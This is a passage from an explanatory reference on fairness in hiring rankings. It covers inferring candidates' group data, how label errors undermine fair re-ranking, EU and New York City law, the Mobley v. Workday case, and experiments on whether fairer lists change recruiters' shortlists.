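Here, women score 1 × (30% − 10%) = 0.2 points lower on average. If the gap is unrelated to how well someone can do the job, the ranking is unfair despite the perfect result in the name test.

Removing a name effect can widen the difference between groups. Suppose the same model also adds 0.16 points for a female name, as in the Japanese study. Women's average score is then 0.04 points below men's. Redacting the names removes the bonus but keeps the penalty for career gaps, so the difference grows to 0.2 points. Keeping the bonus is not a good solution either, since it does nothing for men with career gaps and gives women without gaps an advantage over equally qualified men.

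Removing the gender direction would not necessarily help, because a model can penalise a career gap, an unfamiliar employer or a modest writing style without representing the candidate's gender at all.

Besides swapping names, a platform therefore needs to rank a real pool of applicants and compare the ranks of equally qualified people from different groups. If one group ranks lower, the platform can change career gaps, languages or hobbies one at a time to find the cause, then consider whether that detail matters for the job.

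## Can a platform obtain and lawfully use the group data that correction needs?

A platform can compare how men and women rank, or correct the ranking, only if it knows or can guess each candidate's group. Software can usually guess gender from a first name, but its guesses about ethnicity are often too inaccurate for re-ranking. Even when the data is accurate, a platform has more legal freedom to use it to check for bias than to move people up a list.

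When a platform needs group data depends on the correction method. An audit needs it once, adversarial debiasing needs it only during training, and DetGreedy needs it in every search. Many employers avoid collecting this data, or delete it, so that nobody can use it to discriminate, but without it they cannot find out whether their rankings are discriminatory.

### Asking, guessing or borrowing

The simplest way to learn someone's group is to ask them on a form that recruiters never see. Some people will decline, and those who fear discrimination may decline most often. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates belong to an ethnic minority, and 60 of those 100 leave the question blank, as do 90 of the other 900. Minority candidates then make up 40 of the 850 people who answered, or 4.7%. If a re-ranker's target is based on these answers, it will be less than half the true share of 10%, and the re-ranker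 won't help the 60 who declined.

The second option is to infer the group from a name or photograph, which worked much better for gender than for race in the LinkedIn audit by Behzad and colleagues.

A platform can also borrow statistics that others have collected. American lenders and health insurers use a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname with their address:

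P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose 60% of people with a candidate's surname are white and 40% are Black, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the candidate's area. The weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black, so the candidate has a 1.2 / 1.8 = 67% chance of being Black. If the platform labels all such candidates Black, it will mislabel about one in three of them.

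How others perceive a candidate's group is sometimes a better measure than self-reports. Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, mention that Airbnb deliberately uses data on how guests' race appears to others to study discrimination by hosts. A recruiter who skips a candidate with a foreign-sounding name is reacting to the name, whatever the candidate would have put on a form. But to give a group its share of places, the platform needs to know who is actually in the group.

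### What wrong labels do to a re-ranked list

In the ten-candidate example, suppose the software mistakes the man who scored 0.91 for a woman and the woman who scored 0.86 for a man. There are still four "women" among the ten, so the target stays at 40%. DetGreedy then produces a different top six:

| Place | With correct labels | With two wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, 0.95 | Man, 0.95 |
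| 2 | Man, 0.93 | Man, 0.93 |
| 3 | Woman, 0.86 | Man, 0.91 (labelled a woman) |
| 4 | Man, 0.91 | Man, 0.88 |
| 5 | Woman, 0.82 | Woman, 0.82 |
| 6 | Man, 0.88 | Woman, 0.86 (labelled a man) |

After correction, the top five still contains one woman. The woman who scored 0.86 has dropped from fifth to sixth, behind a woman with a lower score. The platform would not notice, because it has labelled two of the top five as women, which gives a skew of zero.

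Ghosh and colleagues measured this effect with DetConstSort, another of LinkedIn's re-ranking algorithms. In simulations with three or four groups, the lists became less fair as the labels became less accurate, and at some error rates they were less fair than before re-ranking. The measure of ranking quality barely changed, so a platform that monitored only quality would have missed the loss of fairness.

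The researchers then re-ranked three real lists: 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 equestrian athletes. They grouped people by both ethnicity and gender, and compared re-ranking with the best available labels to re-ranking with labels inferred from names or faces. For the chess players, every set of inferred labels produced a much less fair list than the best labels, and one set produced a less fair list than no re-ranking at all. For the equestrians, the inferred labels worked fairly well on average, but some groups were still disadvantaged.

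The errors hurt small groups most. Among the chess players, one tool labelled 17 white and Asian men as Hispanic and three Hispanic men as white, which left Hispanic men with less representation than in the original ranking. Among the founders, all five people the tools labelled as Hispanic men were white or Asian. Another tool failed to identify three high-scoring founders as Black, so the algorithm corrected the apparent shortage by moving two low-scoring Black founders close to the top.

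Small groups are vulnerable to labelling errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates are Hispanic men, and a tool correctly labels 16 of them but also applies the label to 2% of everyone else, or about 20 people. The tool is right about 98% of candidates, yet more than half of the people it labels as Hispanic men are not. If the mislabelled people also have higher scores than the Hispanic men, they will take most of the places meant for the group.

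None of the three lists came from a hiring platform, and the "best" ethnic labels came from paid workers judging photographs. The study is still good evidence that the problem is real, because its error rates came from actual tools. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using inferred labels for re-ranking unless they are extremely accurate. They do not give a threshold, and a correction with two large groups, such as men and women, should tolerate more errors than one with eight.

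A year later, *Subverting Fair Image Search with Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) ran into the same difficulty when it tested whether an attacker could make fair image rankings unfair. The attack did not affect DetConstSort, but only because wrong labels had already made its lists unfair.

### Ranking with uncertain labels or none

A re-ranker can use the estimated probability that a candidate belongs to a group instead of rounding it to a label. A candidate with a 70% chance of being a woman then adds 0.7 to the count of women. *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2022) develops a method for such uncertain data, with theoretical results and simulations.

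This approach makes lists fair only on average. Suppose the top five candidates have probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 of being women. These add up to two women, which meets a 40% target, but there is about a 25% chance that the list contains fewer than two. Ghosh and colleagues consider this acceptable for online dating but not for hiring. That seems too strict for a platform that runs thousands of searches, since an ordinary ranking does not guarantee that any single list is fair either. Their other, more serious objection is that the method depends on knowing the error rate for each group, which a platform without group data cannot check.

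*Fairness in Ranking* (2024) avoids the need for group labels by randomly changing the order, with small changes more likely than large ones. In one test, the competing methods balanced a list by age and sex, and the researchers then checked its balance by housing status, which those methods had not used. With noisy constraints, the randomised method did well against DetConstSort. Random changes can spread attention among people with similar scores, but they do little for a group that a model places far down the list.

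### What EU law allows

The EU's AI Act puts many recruitment systems in its "high-risk" class, whose developers must look for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to correct it. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives examples:

| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Ranks candidates for recruiters | Yes |
| Searches job boards and CV databases for possible candidates | Yes |
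| Ranks self-employed workers for customers | Yes |
| Targets job advertisements at particular users | Yes |
| Suggests vacancies or candidates to an employment agency's caseworkers | Yes |
| Ranks vacancies for a job seeker, who alone sees the result | No |

The law therefore treats candidate rankings and job recommenders differently. The Commission reasons that the job seeker starts and controls the search, outside the employer's recruitment process. But the audits of Chinese job boards showed that a recommender can still steer women towards lower-paid jobs, so this distinction leaves out a real source of bias.

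A ranking tool may still be high-risk under the EU AI Act when a recruiter makes the final decision, if the tool materially influences that decision (Angene, 2026, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*). The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission plans to adopt the final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026 (Secure Privacy, *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*).

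The Act's high-risk rules for recruitment will apply from 2 December 2027, the date set by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities, such as a city employment service, have until August 2030 at the latest.

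The same amendment added Article 4a to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, and this article already applies. It lets organisations process "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The previous rule covered only the developers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers employers who use those systems and developers of other AI systems, so the maker of a job recommender can rely on it too. Gender and age are not special categories, and a platform can process them under ordinary data protection rules.

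An organisation that relies on Article 4a must meet several conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects it, for instance by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and no other party receives the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
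- Its records explain why the processing was necessary.

These conditions suit an audit or adversarial debiasing, since the developer can delete the data when the work is finished. DetGreedy fits them less well, because a platform that re-ranks by ethnicity needs every candidate's ethnicity for as long as it runs searches. To keep the data, it would have to argue that the bias is never finally corrected. Passing the data between a vendor and an employer could also break the ban on sharing it.

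### The ratios New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit, within the past year, of automated tools that substantially help employers decide whom to hire or promote. The employer must publish a summary of the audit. For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each category by dividing its selection rate by the highest selection rate of any category.

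For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate, the share of people in a category who score above the median for the whole sample. The categories are sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women.

In the ten-candidate example, the top five candidates score above the median, so the impact ratio is again 0.38. The law sets no minimum, so an employer may publish that figure and keep using the tool. Other discrimination law still applies, and someone who sues could use the figure to support their case.

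Using the median hides differences at the top of a long list. If half of 500 men and half of 500 women score above the median, the ratio is 1, even if the 25 highest scores all belong to men and a recruiter who reads only the first page sees no women.

The city's guidance also does not let auditors use inferred group data, so employers have to rely on what applicants choose to report or on test data. The law protects only people who have applied for a specific position, so it does not cover a tool that searches a CV database for people to contact. The EU would class the same tool as high-risk.

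The penalty is up to $1,500 per violation per day, but a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found problems with enforcement (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

### Mobley v. Workday

American federal law prohibits both disparate treatment and unjustified disparate impact in hiring. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order does not repeal the statutes, so applicants can still sue over disparate impact.

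The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023 against a company that sells recruitment software to employers. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software from 2017 onwards and was rejected every time. He claims disparate impact by race, age and disability.

Mobley argues that Workday, though not the employer, acts as the employers' agent. The court let that claim proceed in July 2024, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim as a group. HR Dive reports that Workday later argued that the federal age law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, a view two federal appeals courts have taken. The judge still let disparate-impact claims continue in March 2026, according to Law360's *Some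 AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026). In June she also allowed claims under California law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools there (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*).

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group and to refuse the wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. No court has decided whether the software discriminates.

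Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's argument that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the parties obtained for the case contains no ages. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. That weakens the individual stories as evidence against the software, but it does not show that the software is fair, because a collection of rejections would not reveal a modest age penalty. Finding one would require comparing selection rates for older and younger applicants with similar qualifications, and that comparison needs their ages.

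### Is re-ranking by group a correction or a preference?

American law provides a strong case against group-aware re-ranking by race or sex. In the ten-candidate example, DetGreedy moves a man from fourth place to sixth, and would not have done so if he were a woman. A 1991 amendment to the Civil Rights Act also forbids adjusting scores on employment-related tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results by race or sex. Congress was responding to public employment offices, which had reported test results as percentiles within each racial group when they referred job seekers to employers. The method of Nandy and colleagues closely resembles that practice, since it turns each score into a percentile within the person's own group.

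Defenders of DetGreedy can reply that a search result is not a test and that nobody loses a job by moving down two places. The algorithm does not change candidates' scores, and recruiters can still contact anyone on the list. Employers have long tried to widen their applicant pools by advertising or recruiting where an underrepresented group is more likely to look. The Supreme Court has also upheld some voluntary plans to correct a marked imbalance in a workforce, including one in *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), where the employer counted sex as one factor in a promotion.

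Both replies have limits. The 1991 ban covers referring candidates as well as selecting them, so the distinction between sourcing and selection may not protect a platform. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an employer may not discard test results because of race to avoid a disparate-impact claim unless it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable. A platform that moves women up in every search, even where it has found no bias, would struggle to meet that standard. Courts have not settled whether a model's match score counts as a test.

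The 1991 ban does not mention age, and the Supreme Court held in *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004) that the federal age law does not stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones. A platform that knew candidates' ages could therefore re-rank in favour of older candidates with less risk under federal law.

EU law allows more preference by gender, especially before the final decision. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar preference because the employer still had to consider each man's individual circumstances. In *Badeck* (2000), a case closer to sourcing, it accepted a rule that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in fields where they were underrepresented. But in *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that could give a job to a less qualified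 candidate.

These cases concerned public employers, and none involved software. They suggest that a platform can more easily defend showing qualified women to a recruiter than automatically choosing whom to hire. Much would depend on whether the gap between scores of 0.82 and 0.88 reflects a real difference in qualifications or a model that underrates women. Article 4a does not answer this question, because it permits processing data to correct bias but does not authorize treating candidates differently.

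A platform can avoid most of this dispute by using group data only to find the cause of a disparity, then changing the ranking for everyone. If an audit shows that the model penalises career breaks that have no bearing on the job, the developer can remove the penalty for both men and women. The live ranking then needs no gender data, and no candidate moves up or down because of their gender.

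## Does a fairer ranking change who is shortlisted?

In experiments, people pick more candidates from a group when its members appear higher in the list, but their choices usually change much less than the list does. Profile contents and the chooser's preferences also affect who is picked. Most of the evidence comes from paid online participants, and none of it measures whether candidates were interviewed or hired.

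A candidate reaches the shortlist only if the recruiter reads the profile and then picks it:

chance of being shortlisted = chance that the recruiter reads the profile × chance that she picks it after reading

Re-ranking mainly changes the chance that a recruiter reads a candidate's profile. Suppose a recruiter reads 90% of the profiles in the top half of a list and 30% of those in the bottom half, and shortlists 20% of the men she reads and 15% of the women. A woman in the bottom half has a 4.5% chance of being shortlisted. Moving her to the top half triples her chance to 13.5%, but a man next to her has an 18% chance. Their exposure is equal, but the ratio of her selection rate to his is 0.75.

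The two parts are not fully separate, because a recruiter who trusts the ranking may treat a high position as a sign of quality. Moving a candidate up can therefore also make their profile more attractive.

### Choosing workers from a TaskRabbit list

LinkedIn did not report the gender breakdown of the candidates recruiters contacted in its test of DetGreedy. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) studied the gender of the candidates employers chose, using 1,079 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants acted as employers filling three jobs: moving assistance, event staffing and shopping. For each job, they chose four of ten candidates and ranked them by preference.

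The candidates came from three real TaskRabbit lists, each with seven men and three women. For each candidate, participants saw a name, the number of tasks completed, the percentage of positive reviews and a reliability score. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see TaskRabbit's order, a random order or a DetGreedy order. For about half of the participants, they swapped the candidates' genders, so that men were the minority. The table shows the share of choices that went to women when the genders were not swapped.

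| Job | Choices counted | TaskRabbit order | Random order | DetGreedy order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | First choice | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Moving | All four | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | First choice | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Event staffing | All four | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | First choice | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Shopping | All four | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

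DetGreedy raised women's share of first choices by 7 to 17 percentage points, but their share of all four choices rose by only 2.5 to 5 points. Since women made up 30% of every list, a 30% share means participants chose women and men at equal rates. For moving jobs, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's over all four choices rose from 0.71 to 0.93. For event staffing, women already received 29.9% of the choices under TaskRabbit's order, so there was almost no gap to close.

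Which row matters more depends on the job. A customer who needs one person to carry a sofa hires their first choice, so the larger effect applies. A recruiter who interviews all four people on a shortlist gives the fourth choice a chance too, so the smaller effect is more relevant.

Averaged over the three jobs, women's share of participants' choices rose from 27% under TaskRabbit's order to 31% under DetGreedy. If everyone had chosen the first four names, it would have risen from 8% to 50%, so participants were not simply picking from the top of the list. All ten candidates fitted on one page without scrolling, which made it easy to look at them all. Position would probably matter more in a longer list.

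The researchers also picked lists with at most one woman in the top five, so that DetGreedy had something to correct. The average TaskRabbit list may leave less room for improvement.

### Why shuffling worked nearly as well

Random order alone produced between half and two-thirds of the rise in first choices. DetGreedy added 3 to 6 points over random order. With only about 180 people in each group, a gap of that size for any one job could be due to chance.

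Under the logarithmic attention weights used earlier in this reference, TaskRabbit's order gave women 20% to 23% of the exposure, depending on the list. A random order gives them 30% on average, and the DetGreedy order gave them 31%. Much of the benefit therefore came from undoing TaskRabbit's order, which had put most of the women near the bottom.

A man still came first in every list, so DetGreedy did not give women more exposure. Sühr and colleagues set the target for women at 42%, their share of all TaskRabbit workers, and the women moved to second, fourth and sixth place. Given the same scores and target, the version of DetGreedy that LinkedIn described would have put them third, fifth and eighth, so the experiment tested a somewhat stronger correction.

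The 42% target was also well above women's 30% share of the candidates, whereas LinkedIn based its target on the people who matched the search. A 30% target would have required women in fourth, seventh and tenth place. TaskRabbit had already put them there in one of the three lists, so DetGreedy would have left that list unchanged. The results therefore show what happens when a platform promotes women beyond their share of the list. A target based on that share would probably have had a smaller effect.

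### How much the profiles mattered

The three lists differed mainly in how experienced the women were compared with the men. The percentages in this table are women's share of the choices, averaged over the three jobs.

| Women's experience | First choice, TaskRabbit order | First choice, DetGreedy order | All four, TaskRabbit order | All four, DetGreedy order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far fewer completed tasks than the men | 5% | 14% | 18% | 22% |
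| Slightly more completed tasks than the men | 36% | 56% | 46% | 47% |
| No completed tasks, while the men had 0 to 2 | 5% | 14% | 18% | 24% |

Over a whole shortlist, differences between profiles affected who was chosen much more than the order did. Women with slightly more experience than the men received 46% of all choices even when TaskRabbit listed them sixth, eighth and tenth. Women with far less experience received 22% even after DetGreedy had moved them up.

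The middle row also shows why first choices can change more than shortlists. The most experienced candidate in that list was a woman with ten completed tasks, whom TaskRabbit had ranked sixth. DetGreedy moved her to second, and many more participants made a woman their first choice. But women's share of all four choices hardly changed, probably because most people who read the list had included her even when she was sixth.

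Sühr and colleagues conclude that re-ranking works best when the minority candidates have profiles similar to the majority's. When candidates look alike, participants have little besides position to choose by. The conclusion fits the results for the third list, where everyone was nearly new to the platform and DetGreedy raised women's share of the shortlist the most.

Re-ranking may still help over time when women have less experience than men. Past rankings may have placed women low, so that they got fewer tasks and built up less experience. Years of fairer rankings might narrow that gap, even though a single fairer list cannot.

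### What participants thought of women who move furniture

Participants chose an average of 1.06 women for moving jobs, 1.24 for event staffing and 1.23 for shopping. The profiles rotated between the jobs, so differences in experience cannot explain the gap.

The swapped lists measure the preference more directly because only the gender changed, while the profiles and positions stayed the same. Under DetGreedy, the minority candidates received 30.9% of the choices for moving jobs when they were men and 28.5% when they were women. Women did better in event staffing (32.4%, against 27.6% for men) and shopping (32.9%, against 28.7%). These differences of 2 to 5 points are about as large as the effect of re-ranking on all four choices. In a job where employers prefer men, that preference can therefore cancel much of the gain from re-ranking.

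Some participants applied their own idea of fairness. In a sample of 100 of the longer written answers, about 12% said they had tried to choose equal numbers of men and women. A few said they had favoured one gender for one job and made up for it in another. These choices can make the lists look more or less effective. For example, someone who always picks two women will do so whatever the order. A recruiter who fills one vacancy at a time has less opportunity to balance one decision against the next.

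### European and non-European candidates

Five years later, Fabris, Rus and colleagues ran a similar experiment on ethnicity for *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?* (December 2025). They asked 142 online participants in Europe to shortlist candidates for ten jobs, from factory operative to front-end developer. Each list had 10 or 20 invented candidates, and the participant had to pick one or three.

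European and non-European candidates were equally qualified by design. Half of the non-European candidates were long-term residents, whose profiles differed from European ones only in the candidate's name. The other half were recent migrants, who had worked and studied abroad and described their experience in less common terms, such as "line operator" instead of "factory operative".

Participants saw three kinds of order over the ten jobs:

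- The fitness order ranked everyone by how well they matched the job, according to raters who could not see names, employers or universities.
- The discriminatory order filled each place with the best remaining European candidate 80% of the time.
- The positive-action order did so only 20% of the time, so most people near the top were non-European.

The main measure is the relative disparity:

relative disparity = (European selection rate − non-European selection rate) / the higher of the two rates

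If participants shortlist 17% of European and 15% of non-European candidates, the disparity is 0.02 / 0.17, or about 0.12. When the European rate is higher, the selection-rate ratio is 1 minus the disparity.

| Order | Relative disparity | Selection-rate ratio | Disparity where position bias was high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Fitness | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Positive action | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

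The gap between the discriminatory and positive-action orders is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the order changed who reached the shortlist. The study reports more than 10,000 shortlisting outcomes, which must include candidates whom participants passed over, because all 142 people would have made only 4,260 selections if they had picked three candidates for every job.

### Why extra exposure brought parity but no advantage

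The discriminatory ranking put European candidates at the top, and the positive-action ranking reversed the order, giving non-European candidates an equally large advantage in exposure. European candidates had a clear advantage in shortlisting when they were at the top, but non-European candidates at the top were only shortlisted about as often as European candidates.

Fabris and colleagues explain this with attention discrimination, the idea that recruiters put less effort into reading about people from a group they expect to be weaker. A foreign background and a low rank both make a candidate seem less promising, so a recruiter in a hurry may skip the profile. Moving the candidate up the ranking doesn't remove the disadvantage of a foreign background.

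The averages also fit a simpler explanation. European candidates already led by 0.12 under the fitness order, which gave both groups almost equal exposure. The discriminatory order increased that lead by 0.10 and the positive-action order reduced it by 0.11, so position had about the same effect in both directions. The extra exposure was just large enough to offset a disadvantage that had other causes. The researchers report choices but not reading times, so the results cannot show whether participants skipped non-European profiles or read and rejected them.

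The two explanations have similar consequences for a platform. If recruiters still prefer one group when both get equal exposure, the shortlists will not be equal. To make them equal, the platform would have to either find out what recruiters are reacting to or give the other group more than its share of exposure, which is harder to defend legally.

### Why recent migrants fared worse

Nearly all of the disadvantage fell on recent migrants. Participants shortlisted 12% of them, compared with 17% of the European candidates. A foreign name on its own made no visible difference, since participants shortlisted 18% of the non-European long-term residents.

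Wording explains part of the gap. Raters who could not see employers or universities gave recent migrants an average of 3.04 out of 5, compared with 3.28 for long-term residents, although the researchers had designed the two groups to be equally qualified. The raters apparently failed to recognise some of the migrants' experience because it was described in unfamiliar terms. But the migrants' ratings were only 7% lower, while their chance of being shortlisted was 29% lower. Unfamiliar employers and universities probably account for some of the remaining gap, although the experiment did not vary them separately from the wording.

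Interviews in which 12 people with recruiting experience chose candidates while thinking aloud suggest why such details matter. Six considered the location and size of a candidate's previous employers, and four looked for people already living near the job. One called relocation risky and expensive. Others wondered whether foreign candidates would know the language or the local regulations. One participant assumed that people from poorer countries would work hard for less pay, which is a more favourable but exploitative view.

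Moving migrants up the list does not resolve any of these doubts, but a platform could address them by translating unusual job titles into standard ones, stating whether a candidate speaks the required language, and showing which skills match the vacancy. These changes would help anyone with an unfamiliar CV and would not require the platform to know a candidate's ethnicity.

### When position matters most

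The effect of the order also depended on the task. In every condition, less than half of the choices came from the bottom half of the list. The share would be half if position had no influence and all candidates were equally good.

| Condition | Choices from the bottom half |
|---|---|
| Candidates similarly qualified | 31% |
| Candidates differ widely | 18% |
| Full profiles visible | 27% |
| Details require a click | 22% |
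| 10 candidates | 26% |
| 20 candidates | 23% |
| Pick three | 26% |
| Pick one | 23% |
| No mention of AI | 25% |
| Told that AI had selected the candidates | 24% |

The largest difference is hard to attribute to position bias, because when candidates differ widely, those in the bottom half of a fitness order really are weaker. The effect of the click is clearer because the candidates were the same. Showing full profiles led people to choose from the bottom half more often, even though they had to scroll further to reach it. Mentioning AI had no significant effect.

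The discriminatory order produced a disparity of 0.41 where participants chose mostly from the top of the list, but only 0.04, too small to distinguish from chance, where they chose more evenly. This contrast is partly a result of the method, because the researchers sorted the conditions by how people had chosen, and changing the order cannot much affect people who rarely look at it. The contrast still suggests that a platform can reduce the harm from an unfair ranking by making every profile easy to read.

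### Changing who is on the page

Sühr et al. and Fabris et al. each reordered a fixed set of candidates. On a real platform, a search may return hundreds of people, so re-ranking also changes who appears on the first page.

Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *What You See Is What You Get?*, varied the number of women in a list of candidates rather than the order of the list. They randomly assigned a male or female name to each of eight profiles, so that the list contained two, four or six women. More than 4,900 participants on Mechanical Turk saw the eight candidates in random order and picked four to recommend to a friend. The study covered 14 occupations.

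When the page showed four women and four men, participants chose women and men about equally often in ten of the occupations. Women are 5% of orthopaedic surgeons in the United States but received 47% of the choices, and they are 4% of plumbers but received 50%. In seven occupations, including software engineer, women's share of the choices matched their share of the page whether it showed two, four or six women, so raising the number from two to four doubled their expected share of the choices.

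This is the best evidence that a fairer list can lead to a fairer shortlist, and the effect is much larger than in the experiments that only changed the candidates' order. A re-ranker that brings women from the third page to the first may therefore help them more than one that moves them from eighth to sixth place. But the test did not include a ranking algorithm, and the invented candidates were equally qualified. If a platform balanced the page by adding weaker candidates, people would probably choose fewer of them.

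In the other four occupations, participants' own preferences limited the effect of changing the mix of candidates. Participants chose women 60% of the time for obstetrician-gynaecologists and 58% of the time for nannies. No mix of candidates removed this preference, which came mainly from female participants. Participants slightly favoured men as dermatologists and urologists. Some of these choices may reflect which doctor a friend would prefer to see, which is not how a hospital recruits.

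In some occupations, the overall result looked balanced because male and female participants had opposite preferences that cancelled out. A company whose recruiters are mostly of one gender would not get that balance.

Peng and colleagues also report that bias disappeared when they counted only first choices, and suggest that people judge their top candidate more objectively. The evidence for this is weak. Women were 59% of first choices for obstetrician-gynaecologists and 60% of all four choices, so the preference was about as strong, but 100 first choices are too few to establish it statistically. The TaskRabbit results are also evidence against the suggestion, because under the original order women's share of first choices was well below their share of all four.

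### When software recommends candidates

Some hiring tools mark candidates as recommended, which is a more direct signal than a high rank. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), tested how far people follow racially biased recommendations. The 528 participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with similar qualifications, and one was clearly unqualified.

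Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to pick two men from one group and one from the other. The researchers counted how often the white men were in the majority, in 1,526 decisions. The recommendations were simulated, which allowed the researchers to control the bias. These are the results for well-paid jobs:

| Recommendations | White majority among those chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
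| One white and one other candidate | 49% |
| Mostly white candidates | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Mostly other candidates | 25% |
| Only other candidates | 9% |

In the milder condition, 74% of the recommendations favoured white men, a rate based on how three language models had ranked CVs. Participants favoured white men 75% of the time, so their choices were about as biased as the recommendations.

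Participants chose about 95% of the white men and 55% of the others, a severe disparity between candidates with similar CVs (a selection-rate ratio of 0.58). The 90% figure does not mean that white men received 90% of the interviews, because each shortlist had to include someone from both groups.

The similar CVs also gave the recommendations more influence. When two candidates look equally good, following the software is a reasonable way to choose between them. People might be less willing to follow it when it recommends a weaker candidate over a stronger one.

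In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), lead author Kyra Wilson said that people accepted the bias unless it was obvious. The data offer some support for this. Among participants who called the recommendations unimportant, the most extreme bias changed decisions by 4 percentage points when it matched common racial stereotypes and by 49 points when it went against them. These people may have recognised the familiar bias and ignored it, but the comparison was exploratory.

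Taking a test of unconscious racial associations before choosing also seemed to make decisions about 13% less stereotypical. None of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence for using such tests to train recruiters.

### Does a less biased model lead to less biased choices?

In the study by Wilson and colleagues, participants chose candidates from each group at nearly equal rates when the recommendations were neutral, but they also did so without any recommendations. The experiment therefore shows that biased software can create a gap, but it did not test whether fair software can close a gap already present in people's own choices.

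*Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence on whether a fairer ranking changes who is shortlisted. Online participants read eight short biographies without names and tried to pick the four people who worked in a given occupation. Some participants received recommendations from either a simple word-counting model or a neural network.

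The word-counting model correctly identified female surgeons 16 percentage points less often than male surgeons. People who saw its recommendations had the same 16-point gap, while people working alone had a 6-point gap. The neural network had a 7-point gap, and people who used it had a 3-point gap. For paralegals, the gap favoured women. It was 9 points for people working alone, 15 with the word-counting model and 3 with the neural network, although the network's own gap was 11 points.

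People accepted the word-counting model's mistakes more often than the neural network's, following 81% of its wrong recommendations for surgeons, compared with 65%. The screen looked the same in both cases, so the difference must come from which people the models recommended. Peng and colleagues suggest that the word-counting model's mistakes seemed more plausible to people. Because people do not simply copy a model's bias, a platform cannot predict the bias of a shortlist from the model's bias alone.

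In another large experiment, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so they did not filter out the bad advice. The EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that the fair system reduced gender bias without eliminating it, but did not reduce bias by nationality. As with recent migrants, a fairer system helped less where people had doubts of their own.

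### Can online participants stand in for recruiters?

Online experiments can show that position, profile content and preferences each affect choices, because researchers control everything else. They are less reliable for estimating how large each effect would be in real hiring.

Participants have little at stake. Sühr and colleagues paid them 85 cents to fill three jobs in about six minutes. A recruiter knows more about the job and has to justify the shortlist to a client, which could make her read more carefully and rely less on position. But she may have 200 applications instead of ten, and several recruiters in the interviews said that time pressure makes the top of the list more important.

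Online participants may also be less biased than real employers. Without biased recommendations, participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues chose white and non-white candidates equally often, and those in the European experiment did not penalise foreign names. Real employers favoured white applicants in the field experiments described earlier. Participants may try harder to be fair because they know researchers are watching, and employers may have motives that participants lack, such as wanting to hire someone who will please existing customers. If participants are less biased, the experiments overstate how much of a fairer list's benefit remains after recruiters choose from it.

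The researchers found the 12 interviewees through a training programme on algorithmic hiring, so this group probably thought more about bias than most recruiters do. Four said that neither the order nor a candidate's background would affect their decisions. People are often wrong about their own behaviour, and nobody checked these statements against a large number of real decisions.

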